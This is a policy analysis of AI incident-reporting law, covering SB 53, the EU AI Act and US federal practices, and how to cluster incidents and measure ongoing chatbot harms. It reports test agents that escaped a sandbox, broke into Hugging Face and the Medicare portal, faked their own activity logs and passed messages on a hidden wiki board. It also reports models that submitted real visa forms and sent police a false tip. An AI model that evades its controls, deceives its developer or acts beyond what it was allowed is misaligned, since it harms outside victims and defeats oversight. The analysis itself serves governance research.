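In mid-July, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not which model powered the agent, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI, the model's developer, held the records of what caused the breach. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

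On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company connected the attack to OpenAI's tests until three days later. After an alert about its own network, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the name of an OpenAI server. A central office could have made the same connection, but only if both companies had sent it technical details like these, not just plain descriptions of the incidents.

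Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the technical report as a record of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could, in hindsight, have prompted an earlier response. It adds that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet appreciate the agents' message board or its significance.

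That raises a legal question about whose knowledge starts the reporting clock. The clock could have started in May if it's enough for any employee to know the facts, but it started in July if a senior person has to understand what those facts mean. SB 53 counts from discovery and the EU rules count from awareness, but neither term specifies who must have the knowledge.

The finding of 5 July could have made the most difference. If administrator control of OpenAI's own server was a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code's five-day reporting deadline was 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began. An authority could hardly have prevented the attack with one day's notice, but a company that has to decide within five days whether an event is reportable must examine it closely. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, only two days after the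 finding. On 8 July the agents reached the internet again through another flaw in the same software.

### Testing California's answer

At a state Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reports. The four branches of the statute's definition support that answer to different degrees.

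The branch on stolen or altered model weights does not apply, because no published account describes anyone taking a frontier model's weights, and nobody was hurt. Loss of control describes the events well, since the agents left their sandbox and OpenAI did not realise they had attacked another company. But that branch also requires death or bodily injury, so it does not apply either.

The branch on a catastrophic risk that has materialised is harder to dismiss. It covers, among other conduct, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is what happened. Hugging Face was harmed, but no published estimate is close to $1 billion. The branch does not apply if the harm itself must reach catastrophic scale, but OpenAI arguably had to report if a smaller harm from the same kind of conduct is enough. The state has not published its reasoning, but its answer fits only the reading that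 requires catastrophic harm.

The branch on deceiving the developer requires no harm at all. An analyst has to check five elements:

1. *A frontier model.* This is very likely met. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and outside analysts already estimated in 2025 that recent OpenAI models exceeded California's computing threshold, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported.
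2. *Deceptive techniques against the developer.* METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Leaving messages in an unexpected place is weaker evidence, because the agents may simply have used whatever storage they had.
3. *An effect on the developer's controls or monitoring.* The agents got round OpenAI's network controls. Whether the faked logs helped them do so, or misled anyone, is less clear.
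4. *No evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.* OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking of assigned targets, not deception of OpenAI. The exception therefore probably does not apply, although a company could argue that a test of hacking invites evasion of every kind.
5. *Materially increased catastrophic risk.* The agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. That suggests a greater capacity for serious cyberattacks, but the statute gives no measure of "materially".

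On these facts the deception branch arguably applies, so the state's flat "no" is too confident. That may be because Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings, when the evidence of faked logs was not yet public. In September the Office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not address whether the deception branch applies. If the branch applied and OpenAI discovered the deception on 20 July, its report was due on 4 August. The deadline was later if OpenAI established the deception only during the subsequent investigation.

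The legislature intended much of this narrowness. A California Assembly committee analysis lists amendments that limited some categories of critical safety incident "to those that actually result in harm". Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local he believes SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the hack. OpenAI's leadership opposed SB 1047 but has since called for strengthening SB 53. California's attorney general has announced his own investigation of the hack, so the state may still learn facts that it did not get through its reporting law.

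### Did EU law require a report?

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI, cites a European Commission recording and reports that OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) instead reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed a serious incident report about another episode, in which OpenAI's agents had used a dormant German-language wiki as a message board. One filing could have covered both, since the Code of Practice permits joint reports on similar incidents. The Commission has published neither the filing date nor the article under which OpenAI reported, so outsiders cannot check whether the company met a deadline.

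Article 73 did not require the report, because that article covers high-risk systems and these were agents in a cybersecurity test. Article 55 is more likely to have required it, but there are two obstacles to applying it.

Whether the AI Act applies depends partly on the stage of development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, and the research model was never going to be put on the market. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials outside the laboratory, and an accidental escape from a sandbox does not fit that description well. GPT-5.6 Sol was already a commercial product, so Article 55 could apply through it. Its agents ran code on a Hugging Face machine and read protected data.

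The other obstacle is harm, since the only item in the Act's definition that plausibly applies is serious harm to property. It is unsettled whether copied data and stolen credentials count. The Code's five-day class fits much better because it expressly mentions cyberattacks. OpenAI signed the Code, so on the natural reading of its commitment it should have reported by 25 July. But the Code is voluntary, so that commitment is not a legal duty, and the Act's narrower definition prevails if the two conflict.

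EU law therefore did not clearly require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, and the requirement was even less clear for the wiki episode. OpenAI still had reasons to file. The Code states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which makes it less risky to report a doubtful case. The company was also under pressure over its silence. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) cites a Reuters report that officials at OpenAI knew of the wiki episode for weeks before disclosing it. OpenAI replied that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard for how to report misalignment", meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developer intended.

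### The Medicare portal and the unregulated delay

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to the Medicare portal of Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive of the security firm Mitiga, puts the time between the breach and the notice at 84 days.

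Most of that time probably passed before OpenAI knew. Depending on which day in August OpenAI found out, detection took 44 to 74 days, and the notice followed 10 to 40 days later.

A 15-day reporting limit that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident does not limit how long detection can take. If such a rule had covered the portal and OpenAI discovered the access on 26 August, a notice on 10 September would have arrived on the last permitted day, 84 days after the event. If OpenAI had taken a year to discover the access, it would still have complied by reporting within the following 15 days.

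No AI reporting rule clearly covered the portal breach. Most of SB 53 did not apply because nobody was injured. Any report under SB 53 would have gone to California, and any report under the EU rules to European authorities. None of these rules requires a developer to notify an organisation whose systems its agents entered, though Australia's general data breach laws might have applied, depending on what the agents saw.

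### Visa forms and a false police tip

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed another group of incidents. It had asked an unreleased research model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model accidentally closed it, the model submitted the real form instead, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that the State Department confirmed 20 visa applications, all incomplete and none processed.

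In another test, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about someone seen near the scene. A spam filter stopped the message before investigators saw it. Anthropic believes the model was producing sample text and not trying to deceive anyone.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Developer aware | Affected body told | Event to awareness | Awareness to notice |
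|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 9 days | Same day |
| Access to the Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | 44–74 days | 10–40 days |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days | 9 days |
| Visa forms | May to August | Late September | 8 or 9 October | 3 weeks to 5 months | 1–3 weeks |

Accounts of the visa forms disagree on the year. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, citing the New York Times, places all 20 between May and August 2026, and the table uses those dates. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025. If that date is right, Anthropic took more than a year to find those 19.

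The Philadelphia police called the delay over the tip "unacceptable", but Anthropic would have met a limit of 15 days from awareness, which would have ended on 13 October, with six days to spare.

Neither SB 53 nor the EU rules would have required a report of the tip or the forms. Nobody was hurt, no property suffered serious harm, and any deception targeted an outside agency, not the developer. An authority also may not have needed to hear of them, since a single incomplete form is trivial and Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

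Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, in which a model works around a restriction when it cannot complete its task. OpenAI's trouble began in a similar way in May, when its agents received tasks that depended on files they could not reach and started looking for ways to get them. Both companies had therefore seen the same failure, which did almost no damage in Anthropic's case but came before a serious break-in in OpenAI's. A regulator with reports from both could have warned other developers about tests that a model cannot complete as set.

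Anthropic found most of the October cases by searching transcripts, the stored records of what its models did. Nobody had previously examined the records for such cases. The search began in July with cybersecurity tests and later widened. An earlier stage covered about 481 million transcripts and led to a published account of four breaches, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One of the breaches happened in January but came to light only in August. There was about one breach per 120 million transcripts, so staff could not realistically have found them by reading samples.

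A company cannot report what it does not know, so a legislator who wants to speed up detection has to regulate it directly. The law could require developers to search the records of high-risk tests at fixed intervals. It could also start the reporting period when a company *should* have known of an incident, for instance at the first alert that its own staff investigated. Under that rule, OpenAI's reporting period would have started by 27 June. But companies might then set their alarms to go off less often, or report every alert. An easier step would be to require each report to give the dates of the event, the first alert and the discovery. The only date SB 53 requires is that of the incident, so the state cannot tell slow detection from slow reporting.

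### The gap for training, testing and internal use

All these breaches involved models in training, testing or research. Such work can be more dangerous than ordinary commercial use because developers often switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do, but the law covers this work less well.

SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. The main obstacles to reporting are the injury requirement and the exception for evaluations. Developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to the California Assembly's analysis, these summaries are confidential, and amendments removed the assessments from public disclosure. In the EU, the exclusion for research before release could exempt the whole event from the AI Act, whatever harm follows.

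Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the three breaches it disclosed in July happened because a third party had misconfigured its test environment. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the Institute's own tests. In such cases the tester may know first, but SB 53 requires the developer to report, and the deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. A tester who didn't tell the developer would delay the report without breaking that rule. Legislators could close this gap by requiring testers to inform the developer within a day or two, or by counting the deadline from the tester's discovery.

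### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief proposes changes to both the American state laws and the EU regime. Most of its seven recommendations address a failure seen in the cases above.

1. **Include near misses in mandatory reporting.** OpenAI would have had to consider a report on 5 July, before anyone outside the company had suffered serious damage.
2. **Cover training, evaluation and internal use.** This would bring in every case in the table.
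3. **Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.** METR and Redwood investigated at OpenAI's invitation and accepted limits on what they could examine.
4. **Require more reliable attribution of agents.** Hugging Face announced the attack four days before anyone knew whose agents were behind it.
5. **Specify what data developers must preserve.** Anthropic could search for old incidents only because it still had the transcripts.
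6. **Try out safe harbours for candid, early reports.** A safe harbour protects a company from some penalties if it reports promptly and honestly.
7. **Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons.** OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July closed some routes out of the sandbox, and the agents found another by 8 July.

The proposals on near misses and on testing would change the results most, but only if both were adopted. A rule that covered testing but still required an injury would have missed all four cases, and so would a near-miss rule limited to commercial products. None of the seven recommendations limits detection time, so a company could follow them all and still learn of a breach months late. Longer storage and independent investigation would help expose the delay only afterwards.

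The most serious objection to reports as detailed as these is that they could expose those who file them to legal liability. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) raises the same objection to the new federal reporting efforts. The safe harbours are meant to address this, but they would have to leave victims such as Hugging Face able to claim compensation. Otherwise, protecting candid reporting would leave people who had no part in the test to bear the losses.

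### The federal practices of October 2026

On 16 October three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and evaluate AI agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) worked on them with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the agency that helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure. Their central term is "control incident". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that this is an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight their operator has imposed. A "control near-miss" is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

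The definition applies even if nobody is harmed and the effects stay inside the developer's network. OpenAI could therefore have recognised a control incident around 26 May, when a team saw that agents were on the internet without permission. That was 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The agents' takeover of the software server in late June would qualify even more clearly. The visa forms probably also count, although a company might dispute that 20 incomplete forms were "significant".

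The practices call for companies to meet their existing legal duties, which can include cybersecurity reports to CISA, and to voluntarily share information on control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They also call for public disclosure as early as feasible, where appropriate, and for preserving the model and its test environment as far as investigators need them. The document sets no penalty for companies that don't follow the practices.

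"Uninstructed" excludes anything an adversary told the agent to do, for example through hidden text on a web page. This distinguishes between a model that departs from its task and one that somebody has hijacked. But only the operator's records can show which happened. Hugging Face could not have classified the attack against it on 16 July, because it did not know who had instructed the agents or how. An operator may also need weeks to rule out hidden instructions. The rules should therefore require a first report based on the behaviour alone, and a later report on the cause.

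The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar objects that the document is of little use to victims. Its main audience is organisations that train or evaluate agents, and none of the organisations he lists as affected was doing either when an agent reached it. By his count, four companies disclosed roughly 30 such cases between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. He recommends, among other things, that potential victims keep their own access logs for longer and store them where agents can't reach them. His firm has a commercial interest in that advice, but an organisation that hears of a breach after 84 days can investigate only if it still has its records from the day of the breach.

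### The federal reporting process

The White House wants more than voluntary practices. On 4 October, President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which his administration calls "super intelligence". On 9 October, after Anthropic's disclosure, the task force declared that companies must immediately disclose incidents, repair the harm and prevent a recurrence. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," it said, according to PJ Media. The task force did not specify a way to check compliance or a sanction, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. It also did not define what counts as an incident or how soon "immediately" is. A walkthrough of the statement therefore cannot get past the walkthrough's fourth step, which requires precise wording.

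Hoefer reports that the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. According to MeriTalk, the task force's head, Jay Clayton, cited the visa forms on 17 October as an example of why it was considering mandatory reporting. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, had already told CNBC that the government would not simply wait for companies to report on themselves, and raised the possibility of outside audits (reported in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). Audits would address part of the detection problem, since an auditor could check whether a company searches its records at all.

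In November, NIST published the findings of a workshop with more than 400 participants, who identified gaps in monitoring, evidence preservation and contract terms on incident notices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The agency plans to update its main guidance on incident response and may add a section on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports. It also intends to study what information AI incident reports need to contain.

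OpenAI is writing its own escalation triggers, which are to include attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and circumvention of another organisation's security. The company aims to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but nobody outside the company appears to have tested that claim. These triggers are a better model for a legal trigger than SB 53's injury requirement because they depend on behaviour a developer can observe in its own records. But as OpenAI describes them, they govern escalation inside the company and set no deadline for telling a regulator.

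No finished federal reporting process appears to have been public by early December 2026. The task force has until 1 February 2027, 120 days from its creation, to send the president its recommendations. The companies that signed a voluntary White House accord in September have promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. They want the independent committee that will oversee those teams to meet by 31 January, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*.

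## Harms that appear only in aggregate or never stop

Each of the agent breaches was a separate event with an identifiable date, even when the company took months to notice it. Reporting rules suit such events but work poorly when harm builds up from many small incidents or continues without a clear beginning.

*Clustering* means assessing incidents together because they share a cause. It helps when each incident is too small to report but the total is serious. The company can often remove the shared cause, such as a faulty feature. A *standing condition* is a continuing harm across a population with no distinct start or end. Stopping it may require shutting down the whole service, so the authorities mainly need to know whether the harm is getting worse.

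### Thousands of images from one feature

In January 2026, thousands of people used the image generator in xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent, and the pictures spread on the social network X. At the peak, according to Gomez and colleagues, Grok produced about 6,700 such images an hour, or 160,000 a day if that rate had lasted. The users did not coordinate, and a single image might reach only level 2 or 3 on the framework's severity scale, which is too low for escalation.

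Neither the EU nor California has a rule for adding such incidents together. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not specify how many related events would require a report, or over what period to count them. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the harm from "a single incident". The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to report patterns they find while monitoring their models only if those patterns relate to a serious incident. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms, not model developers, to assess systemic risks once a year. No binding rule requires anyone to combine these assessments with reports under the AI Act.

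The harm in the Grok case is only partly cumulative. The research group AI Forensics found that nearly 10% of the content it recovered showed minors in sexual activities. Even one such image is a serious crime in many countries, so an authority has no reason to wait for a pattern. A lawyer could also argue that one image meets the EU definition, as a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. Part of the problem is therefore the severity scale, which rates an image of a child no higher than an image of an adult.

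Gomez and colleagues also give two incompatible accounts of why the case was escalated in their test. In one, the combined harm of all the images crossed the severity threshold. In the other, the harm stayed at level 3 in every category, and the case was escalated because it had spread across borders, with investigations open in twelve jurisdictions. If the second account is right, combining the images did not affect the result, and the argument for clustering would depend on general reasoning and experience in finance rather than on this test.

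### Grouping incidents by cause

Under the framework's clustering criterion, if a new incident shares a cause with an earlier incident or near miss and the two occurred close enough together, the assessor grades their combined harm.

| Shared cause | What has to match | Time window | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | The model, programming interface, training data or another component | About 30 days | Images made with one Grok feature |
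| Contextual | The kind of use or the affected population, across different systems | About 60 days | Emotional dependence on companion chatbots from several companies |
| Capability | A behaviour that arises independently in different models | About 90 days | Several companies' chatbots agreeing with users' delusions |

The windows are longer when the evidence is spread across companies, because people need more time to connect it. Gomez and colleagues offer no data to support the exact figures of 30, 60 and 90 days, so these are best treated as first guesses.

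Finance has a working precedent in DORA, which requires banks and other financial firms to report major incidents in their computer systems. A supplementary regulation from 2024 also covers smaller incidents that recur. Article 8 of that regulation combines them only if at least two occur within six months, they have the same apparent root cause, and their combined effect is large enough to count as major. Gomez and colleagues instead describe the regulation as combining incidents that share a root cause *or* fall within a rolling six-month window. Read literally, their description would join a power failure in March to an unrelated software fault in July.

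Suppose a bank's payment app fails three times between January and May because of the same faulty component, and each failure affects a different 40,000 clients. No single failure exceeds 100,000 clients, one of DORA's size limits, but the three together affect 120,000.

The AI framework has a 30-day window for incidents with a shared technical cause. DORA's window is six times as long, even though a bank can examine its own systems far more easily than an outsider can examine an AI model, which suggests that 30 days is too short. The Russian influence campaigns in the ten-incident test also suggest this, because analysts connected the individual incidents months or years after they happened. By then every window had closed, and the framework has no way to reopen one. A rule could instead let an authority combine older incidents whenever new evidence links them.

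A workable rule must also define how specific a cause has to be. "The same model" would group together every complaint about ChatGPT in a month, and "hallucination", the tendency of models to state falsehoods as fact, would group together most errors by every chatbot. Clusters that broad would constantly exceed any fixed threshold. A better test is whether the cause is narrow enough for somebody to fix, such as one feature or one model update.

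Assessors also need rules for grouping incidents and adding up their harm. Suppose the window is 30 days and related incidents occur on days 0, 25 and 50. Each is within 30 days of the one before, but the first and last are 50 days apart, and the framework's criterion does not settle whether to combine all three or only two. Severity levels can't be added because they are ranks, so three incidents at level 2 do not make a level 6. The assessor has to add up the people hurt or the money lost and then grade the total. Nobody has agreed on a unit for adding up humiliation or distress.

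### From individual complaints to evidence about a group

Users sometimes discover a cluster of similar problems before the company does. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) recounts how users complained online that the chatbot endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after releasing it.

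The complaints reached OpenAI without a formal reporting system because the fault affected almost everyone and produced examples that people enjoyed sharing. A fault that harms a small group, or harms people in ways they would not post about, might never attract that attention. Dai and colleagues therefore propose a standing channel where anyone affected by a particular AI system can report a bad experience. Whoever runs the channel looks for patterns in the reports, having decided in advance which patterns call for action. For example, a hospital might collect doctors' reports about a tool that drafts medical records and find that the tool tends to make mistakes with drugs that patients take on a schedule. An analyst would struggle to find such a pattern in the news-based incident databases, which contain little about how any one system behaves.

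*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) offers a statistical test for such reports. Suppose a bank uses an algorithm to decide on mortgages, and 20% of applicants belong to one group. If that group files 35% of the complaints, it is over-represented by a factor of 35/20, or 1.75. The algorithm may be treating the group worse, or its members may complain more readily.

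To separate these explanations, the analyst divides the number of reports by the number of harmful events, once for the group and once for all applicants. The test assumes that the group's ratio is at most *b* times the overall one. If the group is over-represented by a factor of at least β, then:

relative risk ≥ β / b

*Relative risk* is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, it is at least 1.4, so members of the group suffer harm at least 40% more often than the average applicant. If b could be as high as 1.75, the lower bound falls to 1 and the complaints no longer show any difference in treatment. The analyst cannot estimate b from the reports alone and needs another source, such as a survey of applicants who did not complain.

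With stronger assumptions, an analyst can also estimate what share of the group was harmed. Let *t* be the rate at which harmed members report and *f* the rate at which unharmed members report, each divided by the average reporting rate of the whole population. The harmed share is at least (β − f)/(t − f). If β = 1.5, t = 2 and f = 1, at least half the group was harmed. But small errors in t or f can change the estimate greatly.

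Reports arrive over time, and an analyst who checks after every one will eventually find an imbalance by chance. The test therefore limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm about a group, however often the analyst looks, and corrects for the number of groups. On real mortgage and vaccine side-effect data, Dai and colleagues identified groups known to suffer more harm, using only a fraction of the data that had first revealed the disparities. This is encouraging, but they knew beforehand which disparities existed.

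The test has two important limits for chatbots. It compares groups, so it would not detect a fault that harms all users equally, as the flattering update may have done. It also requires knowing the make-up of the whole population. A bank has this information for its mortgage applicants, but outsiders do not know the ages or health of ChatGPT's users.

A regulator also has to decide who must send such reports. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend that mandatory reporting start with narrowly defined, severe events and that less severe harms be reported voluntarily, partly to avoid receiving many poor reports. Under that plan, the authorities would learn of the small incidents in a cluster only if people chose to report them. Reporting the cluster itself could instead be mandatory. A developer would have to report once it found that a shared cause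 had produced more than a set number of harmful images or complaints, but would not have to report each one.

### Harm from interacting AI systems

Clustering by cause works less well when the cause lies in how several systems react to one another. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that each incident is a single occurrence caused by one system. It cites Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms began to react to each other and prices rose without any explicit agreement. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2020 study of simulated markets in which pricing programs consistently learned to charge above the competitive level without communicating.

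In a walkthrough of the fuel case, each station owner knows its own prices and can see its rivals', but a driver knows only what one tank of petrol cost. Recognising the harm requires prices from the whole market and an estimate of what they would otherwise have been. Article 73 would not apply, because fuel pricing is not one of the high-risk uses in Annex III. Even if it did, the duty to report depends on a causal link between the provider's own system and the incident, and each provider could truthfully say that its program alone would not have raised prices.

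Not every incident with many AI systems has this problem:

- **A shared component fails.** Many products go wrong together because they use the same model. The model's provider can find and fix the fault, so this is an ordinary technical cluster.
- **One operator directs many agents.** The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged messages, but OpenAI ran all of them. Investigators have to find the operator, who may be in another country.
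- **Harm emerges from the interaction.** Independent systems respond to one another, as in the fuel market, and no single provider is clearly responsible.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues also cite the espionage campaign in which attackers split their work into innocent-looking tasks for Anthropic's Claude. The campaign is a good example of harm from many small steps, but it doesn't support their criticism of the guidance well, because a report from Anthropic would fall under Article 55 and the Code of Practice, not Article 73.

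Whoever runs the venue where systems interact may be better placed to report emergent harm. In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another and erased nearly a trillion dollars of market value within minutes. Experts still disputed the cause fifteen years later, but regulators found a practical response, the *circuit breaker*, which halts trading when prices move beyond a set limit. An exchange can apply it without knowing whose program started the fall.

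Triggers based on visible effects may be adequate for any harm that somebody measures continuously, although Gomez and colleagues argue that they are inadequate when the mechanism is new or poorly understood. The circuit breaker is such a trigger, and it works even when nobody understands the mechanism. Similarly, an online marketplace could be required to report abnormal price movements, and a platform for AI agents could be required to report a sudden surge in messages between them. This approach does not work for harms that have no live measure, such as the damage propaganda does to public trust.

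### Psychological harm from chatbots

Psychological harm linked to chatbots is the clearest example of a harm that never stops. A chatbot may reinforce a delusion, encourage dependence on itself, or respond badly to someone considering suicide. Chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, so these conversations happen every week.

Some of the results are separate events that current rules can cover. For example, the Code of Practice applies if a company suspects that its model contributed to a suicide, and it also covers serious harm to mental health. But the authorities could not tell from a series of individual reports whether such harm was becoming more common.

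In October 2025, OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", as quoted by Mengesha and colleagues. With 800 million weekly users, these shares correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

Gomez and colleagues apply the 0.07% figure to psychosis, mania and suicidal ideation combined. That cannot be right if 0.15% of users showed signs of suicidal planning alone, because the combined figure would then be at least 0.15%. Elsewhere they describe the 560,000 users as showing signs of psychosis or mania, which fits the 0.07% figure.

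Neither figure measures how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some of these users were ill before they used it, and the conversation may have helped some of them. Researchers can rarely establish what would have happened to one person without the chatbot. Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for causes across a population, by testing whether a type of interaction leads to harm more often than a baseline rate.

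Anthropic's figures measure potential for harm, not confirmed harm. In a 2026 study that Gomez and colleagues cite, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe potential for this in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations and mild potential in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

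OpenAI's 0.07% is a share of people over a week and Anthropic's 1 in 1,000 is a share of conversations, so the figures don't show that the two services are similar. If somebody has 20 conversations a week, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a severe case, the chance of at least one that week is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%. The companies also looked for different things. Regulators cannot set a common limit until the companies agree on what to count.

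The framework's test for spread also does not work for a standing condition. The test depends on whether harm is still spreading and whether it crosses borders. For a chatbot with users in most countries, both are always true, so the case would stay escalated indefinitely and the authorities would learn nothing from the escalation.

### Counts, rates and missing denominators

To know whether a harm is getting worse, an authority needs a rate, which is the number of harmful events divided by the number of opportunities for them. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the lack of this denominator the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. If reported harms double in a year, the count alone cannot show whether AI systems are failing more often, people are using them twice as much, or detection or reporting has improved.

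Self-driving cars are an exception, because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. In hiring, by contrast, an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but nobody knows how many decisions AI influences.

Even with good records, the harm rate depends on the choice of denominator. Santoro describes three candidates in healthcare: every output of an AI system, every recommendation a clinician responds to, and every patient visit in which AI is active. If ten patients are harmed in a year with a million outputs, 50,000 recommendations and 10,000 visits, the rate is 1 in 100,000 outputs, 1 in 5,000 recommendations or 1 in 1,000 visits. A company that may choose its own denominator can make the same ten injuries look rare or common.

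Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many chatbot conversations in the United States involved a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They tried to separate harm from use by also estimating in how many of those conversations the chatbot encouraged the thoughts or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
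| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

By these estimates, the share of chatbot conversations that were harmful fell, but the number of harmful conversations rose by 1.6 million. Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as "mitigating", though their model gives that classification a probability of only 58.6%.

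The estimate is weaker than it looks in the table. Outside data on the content of these conversations is so scarce that the estimate uses OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users for all chatbots and both years. The threefold rise therefore comes entirely from growth in users. If people had become twice as likely to discuss suicide with a chatbot, this method would not have detected it. The share of harmful responses also comes from OpenAI's own evaluations, which the company published partly as graphs and relative changes. An outside analyst cannot do much better until companies disclose how many people use their services and how often.

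### Setting a tolerance

Banks face a similar problem with fraud, which never stops. They compare losses with a baseline and escalate when the amount, its rate of change or its distance from the expected range exceeds a limit. The Bank of England also requires firms to set "impact tolerances", which mark the points at which disruption to important services becomes intolerable. Gomez and colleagues propose the same approach for standing conditions in AI. A *tolerance* is an agreed limit on the rate or change of a continuing harm, and exceeding it triggers escalation.

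A tolerance can limit the rate or the number of people, and the choice matters when a service is growing. At OpenAI's rate for signs of psychosis or mania:

- 0.07% of 800 million weekly users is 560,000 people.
- 0.07% of 1.2 billion weekly users is 840,000 people.

The number affected rises by 280,000 with no change in the rate, so a limit on the rate would never trigger escalation. A limit of 700,000 people would trigger it when the service reached a billion users. A regulator needs limits on both, because the rate shows whether the product has become more dangerous and the number shows how many people may need help from health services.

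The rate tolerance must also allow for chance. Suppose a company checks a random sample of one million users each week and the normal rate is 0.07%. It expects to find 700 cases, but random variation will produce somewhat more or fewer. The standard error, the usual measure of that variation, is:

√(0.0007 × 0.9993 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.0026 percentage points

A common choice is to set the alarm threshold three standard errors above the baseline, at about 0.078%, or 779 cases in the sample. In a service with 800 million users, a rise from the baseline to this threshold would mean about 63,000 additional people a week. The count would exceed the threshold by chance alone in about one week in 740, so the probability of at least one false alarm in a year of weekly checks is roughly 7%. A company could reduce this risk by requiring two high weeks in a row, but the alarm would then come a week later.

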